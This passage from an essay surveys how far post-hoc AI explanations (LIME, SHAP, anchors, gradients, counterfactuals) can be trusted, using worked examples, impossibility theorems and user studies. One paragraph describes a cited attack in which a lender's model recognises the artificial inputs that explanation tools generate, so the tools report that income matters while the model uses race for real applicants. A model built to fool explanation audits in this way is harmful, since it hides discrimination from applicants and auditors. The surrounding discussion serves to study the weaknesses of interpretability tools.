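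Later work supports the comparison. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) considered the questions a curious person might ask about a spam filter. They concluded that current explanation algorithms can answer only those that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes people understand. Except in the easiest cases, the answer is an approximate model.

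Feature weights alone don't show where an explanation holds. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Tim Miller in which someone identifies a creature with six legs and four wings as a bee. If told that it has three wings, they would assume that a bee had lost one. If told that it has two, they might decide it is a fly. They would accept that it was a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. The weight that "number of wings" should get therefore depends on how large a change we consider and how the number of legs changes at the same time. A single number can't express this, and a reader can't tell from a list such as "wings 0.6, legs 0.4" that it holds only for small changes.

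The pendulum formula doesn't include its range of validity either, but a student can look that up or derive it, whereas someone who receives a list of weights usually has nowhere to look. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a trade-off between an approximation's simplicity, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there. A developer who reports only the weights has made this trade-off without disclosing the resulting domain or accuracy.

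Their 2019 complaint that researchers avoid finding out where explanations stop working is now partly out of date. Dhurandhar and colleagues search for a region in which an explanation stays faithful, and Ribeiro and colleagues followed LIME with "anchors", which are if-then rules with an estimate of how often they hold. But the standard output of LIME or SHAP is still a set of weights that doesn't include the range over which they hold.

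### Are these explanations idealisations?

Surrogates work differently from the models they explain and sometimes give different outputs. Critics conclude that they offer rationalisations instead of understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the best scientific models also differ from what they explain in both ways. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not interact, although they do. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and most agree that they can help people understand.

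Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its sums are simple enough to calculate by hand. It greys out the parts of an image that made no important difference, much as the gas law sets the interaction between molecules to zero. It also concentrates on small changes, which are often the useful ones. A loan applicant would rather know the effect of a slightly higher income than the effect of a completely different borrowing history.

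This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a false explanation must be worthless. Fleisher also presents it as an answer to Mittelstadt and colleagues, but it works less well against them because they agree that false models can be useful to people who know their limits. Fleisher says that scientists understand the gas law's boundary conditions well, but he doesn't show that the same is true of LIME.

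On Fleisher's account, setting a quantity to zero signals that it doesn't matter in that case, because any competent user can see that the zero is false. A physicist, for example, knows that molecules interact even when a model sets their interaction to zero. Someone looking at the greyed-out background of an image has no such knowledge of the network and may conclude that the background never matters, although Fleisher himself says that a feature LIME treats as unimportant could change the output if it changed enough.

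Fleisher considers another difference in a footnote. Physicists can derive the gas law from a fuller theory as a special case, but nobody derives LIME's weighted sum from a network in this way. He replies that idealisations can serve their purpose without such a derivation, citing examples from the philosopher Michael Strevens. However, the derivation allows a physicist to calculate the gas law's error in advance.

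In machine learning, the trained model itself is something like the fuller theory. A developer can run it on any input and compare the result with the explanation. But developers usually lack a formula like θ₀²/16 that gives the error for a whole range at once. One exists when a model's slope changes slowly. Suppose the courier model's slope, in minutes per kilometre, never changes by more than 0.4 over any one kilometre. Then a straight line that matches the model's value and slope at 8 km can be wrong by at most 0.4 × 3² / 2 = 1.8 minutes at 11 km. For large networks, the bounds that developers can prove are often too loose to help.

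Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a good idealisation from a deceptive one. The ideal gas law counts as good because physicists can add terms for the molecular interactions it leaves out and see that, at low pressure and high temperature, those terms hardly matter. She contrasts it with a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

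The Dutch case shows that stating a range isn't enough. The 5 km limit was definite, but it distorted the comparison people wanted to make between roads and farms. Similarly, a surrogate of a loan model could be accurate for almost every applicant and still be wrong about the few for whom the lender's use of age or postcode changes the decision. Sullivan concludes that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods are prone to failures of idealisation, though she thinks researchers can reduce them.

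*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc methods can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge that the explanations are approximations and test them rigorously. Defenders and critics of these methods therefore disagree mostly about how often current explanations meet conditions that both accept.

### Does a deeper explanation solve the problem?

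Buijsman's version of Woodward's account seems to offer a way to build scope into an explanation. It requires an explanation of a model's output to be a rule that matches the model, within a chosen tolerance, on the actual input and on at least one other input with a different output.

Saliency maps fail this test because they show which pixels matter, but not how the output would change if the pixels changed. Buijsman still considers them useful for finding faults, such as a tank detector that relies on the sky. LORE, a tool that produces rules, comes closer. One of its explanations is that a loan model turns down a clerk under 26 who has an income of 800 and no car, but would approve the loan if the income were above 900. The applicant can't tell what would happen at 850, because the rule covers only refusals and the alternative covers only incomes above 900.

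However, the test is easy to pass. "Each extra kilometre adds 3 minutes" passes if it is right at 8 km and 9 km, even if nobody knows that it fails at 18. A rule that works from 5 to 11 km is deeper, and in that sense better, than one that works from 7 to 9, but a developer can supply the deeper rule without saying where it stops working.

Buijsman suggests that an explanation can gain depth by covering several models. For example, anglers like to be photographed holding a tench, so one image classifier learned to recognise the fish by the fingers around it. The explanation is that fingers and tench appeared together in the training photographs, so using fingers as a cue was an easy way to improve accuracy. The same kind of explanation applies to recruitment software that rejects women for engineering jobs.

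Of these examples, this one is the closest to the pendulum. Someone who knows about the fingers can predict that the classifier will call other hand-held fish tench, and that adding photographs of tench without fingers would help. But this explanation depends on knowing what was in the training data and why. A heat map may lead a person to think of the explanation, but doesn't contain it.

### Severe tests

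When there is no fuller theory from which to calculate an explanation's error, we have to test where the explanation holds. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. Checking the dispatcher's rule at 7.9 and 8.1 km is a poor test, because almost any rule fitted at 8 km would pass.

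A severe test needs a definite claim, such as "the rule stays within 2 minutes of the model for trips of 5 to 11 km". The developer can query the model at 300 distances chosen at random from that range. If the rule were off by more than 2 minutes on at least 1% of the range, the chance of finding no failures would be less than 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rule holds on at least 99% of the range. A single failure would refute the original claim, since this model always gives the same estimate for the same distance.

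A developer can change one input to a model, hold the others fixed and see what the model does. Scientists can seldom test a cause so directly. Medical researchers, for example, can't see how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, and they have to consider hidden causes that affect both the treatment and the outcome. Representative test cases are harder to choose when a model has thousands of inputs, but that hardly justifies reporting no error rate.

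An overall score is not enough either. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best feature-importance method agreed with the original model on nearly 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. Such a score measures how often an explanation fails, but a user looking at a single case also needs to know which cases it fails on.

### What would a model explanation have to include?

To match what physicists can say about a pendulum, the courier firm could give its dispatchers something like this:

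> For trips of 5 to 11 km, this version of the model adds about 3 minutes for each extra kilometre, to within 2 minutes. We compared the rule with the model on 300 random trips in this range and found no exceptions. On longer trips the rule overestimates the time, by 10 minutes at 18 km. We have not checked the rule below 5 km. We trained the model on trips of 1 to 20 km and have not tested its estimates on longer ones.

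The statement gives a rule, a tolerance, a range and the result of a severe test. It also covers Hesse's three categories by distinguishing trips for which the rule works, trips for which it fails and trips nobody has checked. "This version" is a proviso, because the rule may no longer hold after the firm retrains the model. The list of provisos is incomplete, as Hempel would expect, since it leaves out snow, for example.

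Writing such a statement is harder for other kinds of model. A dispatcher can read the length of a trip off a map, just as a student can measure a pendulum's swing. A radiologist can't see whether an X-ray lies within a certain distance of another in a space of a million pixel values, so even an accurate range in those terms would be useless to them. Computation is also a constraint. Oh cites proofs that for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both interpretable and guaranteed to be faithful takes an impractical amount of computation, so the most anyone can usually offer is a tested claim with a known error rate.

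The final sentence of the courier statement is about the model's domain of competence, so the firm had to base it on its records of the training data and of its tests on real trips.

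## How far from the case it explains does a local explanation hold?

The courier firm could state a range for its rule because it had compared the rule with the model on trips of different lengths. LIME and SHAP also run the model on inputs other than the one they explain. Someone has to choose those inputs and how much each one counts. These choices change the numbers in the explanation, but users normally see only the numbers.

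### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose a model has one input, x, and computes h(x) = x³. We want to explain its output at x = 1 by giving x a weight. One way to get the weight is to run the model on inputs spread evenly between 1 − w and 1 + w, fit a straight line to the outputs by least squares, and take the slope.

To find the slope, let u = x − 1, so that h = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The least-squares slope is the average of u × h divided by the average of u². The range is symmetric around u = 0, so odd powers of u average to zero and only the terms 3u and u³ contribute. The average of u² is w²/3 and the average of u⁴ is w⁴/5, which gives:

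> slope = 3 + (w⁴/5) ÷ (w²/3) = 3 + 0.6w²

| Inputs used | Slope | Line's value at x = 1 (the model gives 1) | Largest error in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 0 to 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| −1 to 3 | 5.4 | 5 | 11.2 |

The model and the explained input are the same in every row, but the "importance" of x nearly doubles. Each slope is that of the best line for its range, so none is a mistake. Someone who reads only "x: 5.4" can't tell which range it came from, or that the line is off by up to 11.2 in that range.

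LIME does much the same with many features at once. With h for the model and g for the explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the g that minimises

> L(h, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

> where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (h(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the input being explained, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words or image patches the copy still has. L adds up the squared gaps between model and explanation. The weight πₓ shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. Ω penalises complexity, and in the experiments on text it rules out any sum with more than K words.

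The width σ sets the range, as w does, but the range fades out gradually instead of ending at a cutoff. A copy at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of one right next to x, and a copy at distance 2σ gets 2%. If we sample x³ evenly along the whole number line and apply these weights, the fitted slope at x = 1 is 3 + 1.5σ², which is 4.5 for σ = 1 and 9 for σ = 2.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights samples by their proximity to the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found that LIME's explanations vary with the random sample and with how close the samples lie to the input, even for models with high test accuracy. Drawing more samples reduces the first kind of variation but not the second, because there is no correct kernel width σ that more samples could identify.

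A least-squares line also doesn't have to pass through the point it explains. The line fitted over −1 to 3 gives 5 at x = 1, where the model gives 1. Forcing it to match the model there leaves the slope at 5.4 but raises the root-mean-square error from 3.8 to 5.5. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with a method that imposes this constraint, on 160 tasks. LIME often fitted the neighbourhood better, but the larger its advantage, the more it tended to misstate the model's output at the explained input (r = 0.92). On 56 tasks, LIME had the worse fit even though it could choose from more explanations.

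Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the user the result. This would help, but the estimate would be an average over whatever neighbourhood σ defines, and it would leave out changes that the ones and zeros can't describe. For example, a model might call sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no choice of patches to grey out would reveal that.

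### Gradients

As w shrinks towards zero, the slope in the cubic example approaches 3, the derivative of x³ at 1. With several inputs, the gradient is the list of derivatives, one for each input. Some saliency maps show the gradient directly, with one derivative for each pixel.

Computing a gradient requires no choice of neighbourhood, but the gradient is exact only in the limit of a domain of size zero. For the model x³ at x = 1, the gradient is 3, and the line with that slope through the explained point stays within 0.1 of the model from about 0.81 to 1.18. (It also does so in a tiny interval around −2, where it crosses the curve again.) We can calculate this range only because we know the whole model, since models with the same output and gradient at x = 1 can have different ranges. The same line matches the model 3x − 2 everywhere, but it stays within 0.1 of the model 1 + sin(300(x −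 1))/100 only from about 0.97 to 1.03.

### SHAP and the choice of baseline

SHAP compares an output with an average. For a model with a set F of M features, the share of feature i is

> φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of features from F that leaves out i

Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in some background data. If we reveal the features one at a time, the share of feature i is the change in this average output when we reveal it, averaged over all possible orders.

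With a single feature, the share is h(x) minus the average output over the background. For x³ at x = 1, the share is −1 if the background values are spread evenly from 0 to 2, −4 if they are spread evenly from −1 to 3, and +1 if the only background value is 0. A negative share means only that the output is below average for that background. It doesn't mean that raising x would lower the output, since x³ never decreases.

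Lundberg and Lee show that for a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Suppose a model adds 3 minutes per kilometre. For an 8 km trip, distance has a share of −6 minutes if the average background trip is 10 km, and +6 minutes if the average is 6 km.

Integrated gradients has a similar problem. Its score for a pixel includes a factor equal to the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even in a picture of a black dog.

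Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP can also be written as a LIME-style fit with different weights. With 10 features, SHAP gives an altered copy that keeps one feature the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME would give the copy that keeps nine the most weight of the three because it is closest to the original. An early version of this work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that swapping one set of weights for the other significantly changed how the effects of a non-linear model were divided among features.

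SHAP is therefore called a local method, although it relies heavily on inputs far from the one it explains. Its shares always add up to the model's output for that input, which LIME's may not. But SHAP doesn't specify a neighbourhood in which the shares hold, or give a rule that we could apply to a nearby input and compare with the model's output.

### Simplicity, accuracy and size

An explanation can be accurate over a wide range of inputs if it is allowed to be complicated. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes the smallest and largest regions an explanation can cover. An explanation that covers only the explained input can be perfectly accurate by repeating the model's output, which tells us nothing new. One that covers every possible input has to replace the whole model.

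As a compromise, regional explanations divide the inputs into regions and give a simple rule for each. For x³ between 0 and 2, a single line has a slope of 3.6 and a largest error of 2.4. Splitting the range at 1 gives slopes of 0.9 below it and 6.9 above, and reduces the largest errors to 0.3 and 0.8. Four lines on equal pieces bring the largest error down to about 0.2. Each line comes with its range, so users know when to switch, but they have more rules to remember. A region's rule can also describe a particular case in it poorly. At x = 1, for example, the model's slope is 3, while the lines on either side have slopes of 0.9 and 6.9.

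*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem about this trade-off. The best explanation of a given type, such as a straight line, has some largest error over all inputs. Any explanation of that type, however accurate near its own input, has an error at least that large in some other neighbourhood. For x³ between −1 and 3, every straight line is wrong by more than 6.5 somewhere. The theorem holds whatever the form of the model, but it does not establish where this error occurs, which might be among inputs that no user will ever have.

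### Rules that include their range

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), written by the inventors of LIME, criticises LIME for not indicating the local region in which its explanations apply. The paper shows LIME explanations of two outputs from a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. In one, "not" had a positive influence because the sentence contained "not bad". A reader could easily apply this to the other sentence, where "not" had no such influence.

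Their alternative, an anchor, is an if-then rule such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". The rule has to apply to the explained input, and two numbers describe it:

> precision = the probability that h(z) = h(x), for an altered copy z to which the rule applies

> coverage = the probability that the rule applies to an altered copy z

The software starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, running the model on more copies until there is enough evidence that the precision is above a threshold, usually 95%. Among the rules that pass, it gives priority to those with high coverage. For a loan model, one anchor was "if the credit score is 649 or less, predict a bad loan". A user can check whether this applies to another borrower without calculating anything. If it doesn't, the user knows that the rule gives no information about that borrower.

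This is progress, but precision and coverage both depend on how the software makes its altered copies. We can turn the cubic model into a classifier that outputs "high" when x³ is at least 0.5, which happens when x is at least 0.79. With copies spread evenly from −1 to 3, the rule "if x is at least 0.68, the output is high" has 95% precision and 58% coverage. But it is wrong for every x between 0.68 and 0.79, so it would be useless to someone whose inputs mostly fall in that range. With copies spread evenly from 0 to 2, the software could lower the limit only to 0.73 while keeping 95% precision.

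The copies for images are stranger. To test whether parts of a dog are enough for the network to output "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept those parts and replaced the rest with other pictures. It still did so when the dog was underwater or had a human body. We can learn something about the network from these tests, but the coverage is a poor guide to how many ordinary photographs the rule applies to.

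### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to find a counterfactual by choosing the input x′ that minimises

> λ(h(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the user wants and d is the distance from the actual input. The software increases λ until h(x′) is close enough to y′. To get from 1 to 8 in the cubic example, the answer is x′ = 2. The choice of d matters when there are several features, because it determines whether, for instance, an extra £1,000 of income counts as a larger change than an extra year in the same job.

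The answer x′ = 2 is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that x = 1.5 gives 4.5 or that x = 3 gives at least 8. An explanation that an income of £30,000 would have been enough doesn't guarantee that £31,000 would be too, though an applicant who hears it will probably assume so.

A counterfactual would cover more inputs if the software could prove that no closer input gives the wanted decision. The applicant would then know that every smaller change, as measured by d, fails. A search through a large network may stop at the first acceptable answer it finds, without proving that no closer one exists.

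### Inputs that never occur

When LIME greys out half a photograph, it produces an image unlike any the model saw in training. SHAP has the same problem if it fills in missing features independently. In explaining a courier model's estimate for an ordinary trip, for example, it might combine a July date with snow. The model will return an estimate for this trip too, and that estimate will influence the explanation of the ordinary one.

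Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this in principle, because it averages over the values that are plausible given the known features, but they then assume that features are independent to make the calculation easier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that the original definition, without this assumption, can give a large share of the credit to a feature the model ignores. For example, if fuel use goes up with distance, revealing the fuel use changes the expected distance, so fuel use gets some of the credit even in a model that ignores it.

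A dishonest developer can exploit unrealistic inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites, among other work on manipulation, a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues. For example, a lender that wants to discriminate by race without being caught could add a component to its model that recognises artificial records. The model then uses race for genuine applicants and income for artificial records. LIME and SHAP run the model mostly on artificial records, so they report that income matters, which is true for those records but false for genuine applicants.

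### What attributions can't establish

Even with an honest developer, attributions may not answer the questions people ask. Bilodeau and colleagues studied questions such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline.
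- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

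Suppose a user decides between "increasing" and "decreasing" by looking at an attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer for each kind of model, in the worst case. The theorem states that

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both.

In the cubic example, x³ averages 5 over a background from −1 to 3, so its output of 1 at x = 1 gets an attribution of −4. A model that computes 2 − x close to x = 1 and rises steeply further away can also average 5. It also outputs 1 at x = 1, so it gets the same attribution, even though it is decreasing there while x³ is increasing. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a model's output rises or falls near x = 1.

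To test whether this worst-case result matters for trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated how the network would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because the networks there were simpler. On images, every method was close to guessing.

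The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which can reliably show whether a small enough change affects the output. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, which gives developers a result they can interpret. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the input. Their formula implies that five random queries would detect such an effect 92% of the time. They estimate that testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

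*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Attributions to individual features fail for these functions, but attributions to groups of features can work.

Günther and colleagues ask more generally how much someone learns from an explanation after already seeing the output. Many possible models would give that output, and fewer would also give that explanation. They call the explanation informative if this smaller set of models is less complex than the larger one, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is differentiable, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if all we know is that it is a decision tree.

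An explanation that is uninformative in this technical sense may still rule out some models. It could become informative if the user also knew that the tree is shallow, or that the model's output and slope change slowly. The developer could also vouch that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood, as the courier firm does for trips of 5 to 11 km. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, current local explanations are unlikely to satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

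An explanation may also no longer hold after the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that carry nearly the same information, such as a trip's length and the fuel it uses. One trained model might rely more on length, while an equally accurate one relies more on fuel. A faithful ranking of the features would differ between the two models, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. The paper therefore concludes, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" here means that it puts every pair of features in order. A faithful ranking can still be right about one trained model.

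### Checking explanations from outside

A developer can find an explanation's domain by querying the model. Rejected job applicants, who can't query it, could pool the decisions and explanations they received to check whether these are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases this check would take.

One approach to auditing explanations treats a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier for that region. LIME, gradients and anchors fit this description, at least approximately, while SHAP doesn't. Suppose a company explains an applicant's rejection by saying that "anyone with under two years' experience is rejected". An auditor looks for other applicants with under two years' experience and checks whether the company rejected them too. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the company's explanations mispredict its decisions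 too often within their own regions.

The audit works only if other applicants fall within the region. Let λ be the share of all cases in the smallest region. The theorems show that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The lower bound assumes that the auditor sees only randomly drawn cases with their outputs and explanations, that at least one feature is continuous in the data, and that λ is small compared with the error the auditor will accept. It is a worst-case result, showing that some model and set of explanations would defeat the auditor. The upper bound shows that the audit is feasible when the regions are large.

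The region where a local explanation holds can be very small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere covers the region within some distance of that point. Either the explanation disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in that region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 for 10 features and about one in 69 trillion for 30.

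Pooled data can work for anchors on tables with a few columns, but it doesn't work for most explanations of images. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. They add that even a successful audit wouldn't be enough for trust, because explanations can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways.

### Robust explanations

People without access to the model can also compare explanations with each other. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same case, and different explanations of different cases. Explanation method robustness applies to a single method E. If z is an input together with its output, and d and d′ measure differences between explanations and between cases, it requires that

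> if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ

> if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > δ′

The tolerances depend on the context. Two different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version of the second condition, in which different cases may share an explanation, but only rarely.

Popular methods fail both criteria. SHAP and LIME often disagree. Adding a constant to every input can change some saliency maps even when the network's output stays the same. Other saliency maps look very similar for a trained network and one with random weights, so they are unlikely to show what the network has learned.

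Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret than instability within a single method. For the cubic model at x = 1, the gradient is 3, the slope of a line fitted over −1 to 3 is 5.4, and the SHAP value with the same range as background is −4. All three are correct, but they describe different things. Schuster and Boge rightly require the methods to have the same goal, and for local explanations this should include the same neighbourhood or baseline.

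Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either, as they acknowledge. The evidence so far shows that failing the criteria is a bad sign, but nobody has yet measured how strongly passing them correlates with being correct. Measuring that would require models for which researchers already know the correct explanation. Researchers can instead compare explanations with what experts say should matter, but Oh and Jin point out that this works only if the model has already learned the relationships the experts assume. For example, a radiologist would have rated the COVID-19 networks' saliency maps poorly for highlighting the left-right markers on the films, even though the networks were using those markers.

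## Can an explanation show that a model is outside its competence?

The saliency maps of the COVID-19 networks would have looked the same if the left-right markers had been a sound basis for a diagnosis. This applies to post-hoc methods in general, because they compute an explanation from a model h and an input x. Whether x lies in the domain of competence depends on the gap between h(x) and the true value f(x), and these methods don't use f(x). If f(x) were different, the model could be wrong at x instead of right, and the explanation would not change.

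The courier firm's model predicts 35 minutes for a 60 km trip that takes 100 minutes. Suppose a firm in another region has the same model and identical records for trips of up to 20 km, but its 60 km trip takes 36 minutes because a motorway runs from the depot to the customer. Both dispatchers get the explanation that extra distance makes no difference. The model is accurate at 60 km in one region and badly wrong in the other, so no rule for reading explanations could be right in both. Using the training data as well wouldn't help, because the two firms have the same records.

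The argument is valid, but it only shows that an explanation can't prove a model is outside its competence. It also applies to anything else a developer can calculate without new facts about the world, including a classifier's probability for its own output. Such calculations can still be useful evidence. A person who reads an explanation can also add facts that the explanation method didn't have.

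### What the user already knows

In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Lars Holmberg tested whether people could make sense of saliency maps for everyday objects. The network was a ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Eight students and two machine learning researchers used a website to look at photographs of animals and headgear with the network's labels. They could switch between four saliency methods for the animals and five for the headgear. Holmberg didn't tell them which classes the network could recognise.

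The network labelled a photograph of a horse "great dane". Two participants used the highlighted areas to work out why the network had classified the horse as a large dog, and concluded that it had no class for horses. A participant also realised that some classes were missing when the network labelled a top hat "cowboy hat" with 51% probability. If these inferences are sound, an explanation helped people find a limit of the network's competence.

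However, the participants could already see that the label was wrong, because they knew what a horse looks like. The highlighted areas only helped them guess why. Their guess may also have been wrong, because although ImageNet has no class called "horse", it has one called "sorrel", which contains photographs of reddish-brown horses. The network had therefore trained on some horses, and may simply have confused two of its classes. A map that highlights a horse's body is compatible with either account.

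The study wasn't designed to measure how often such inferences succeed. Participants ticked the methods they found useful for each image, and Holmberg reported each method's share of the ticks. For animals, two versions of Grad-CAM received 38% and 35%, a method that covers up one square of the image at a time received 19%, and integrated gradients received 7%. These shares don't show how useful the methods were overall, because four equally good methods would have received 25% each even if all of them were useless. The study also had no comparison group without explanations. Holmberg stressed that the methods' usefulness depended heavily on people's ability to compare the highlighted areas with what they knew.

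Holmberg's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Neural networks in context*, uses "out-of-distribution" as a core term for describing decisions that people make with a network's help. In *When can we trust an AI system?*, a Malmö University article about the thesis, he distinguishes two situations. If a network sorts batteries for recycling almost as well as a person, the person can judge its outputs, so the system only needs to be useful. If the network outperforms the person, it also has to be truthful. His example is a network that identifies a mushroom as a champignon. Someone who can't tell a champignon from a poisonous lookalike can't check the identification from the photograph, although they might learn something from where the mushroom grows or how it smells.

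This distinction creates a problem for Holmberg's 2022 suggestion that saliency maps might be most useful for medical scans, microscope images and satellite photographs. In such images, a network can draw attention to details that people have overlooked, but users often can't easily tell whether those details matter. The horse was easier to judge because people could recognise it without a network.

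### The wolves and the snow

The best-known evidence that explanations expose bad models comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background.

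Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which left the snowy patches visible and greyed out the rest, and answered the questions again.

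| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but there was no control group. Even without an explanation, some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same ten photographs, especially as both errors pointed to it and 12 had noticed it the first time. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and being asked how the classifier worked would have encouraged them to look for a cue.

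A less famous experiment in the same paper gives better evidence for the value of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" with a version trained after many such words were removed. The original was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one for the web pages. The researchers recruited people online who knew the basics of religion but weren't machine learning experts, and showed them explanations of six predictions from each classifier. Most picked the one that did better on the web pages.

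In a follow-up, similar participants marked words that the worse classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of participants' time, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen.

These participants supplied the facts about the world that the general argument requires, since they knew that "Posting" has no bearing on whether a message is about atheism. The text explanations named the cue, which made this knowledge easy to apply. An image explanation only marks an area, so the viewer has to decide which property of that area matters.

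### Cues that nobody has named

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Such cues are common in popular datasets, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), and the test data often contain them too, as in the newsgroup example. The practical problem is finding cues that nobody suspects.

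Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks in which they had planted faults, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class, so that a network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

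To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class associated with the cue, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps using a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

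The maps were informative if a user already suspected the tag and looked at X-rays that contained it. On the hand X-rays, maps from the spurious network scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three datasets. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have rejected a sound network. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the user knew about it.

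To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared maps from spurious and normal networks on images without it. A high score means the maps don't distinguish the two networks. One method, guided backpropagation, scored 0.64 to 0.75. The other three scored only 0.32 to 0.42, so by the researchers' own scale their maps did differ between the networks. This fits the paper's negative conclusion only loosely. In practice, though, a user has one network and no normal copy to compare it with, so the difference won't alert them.

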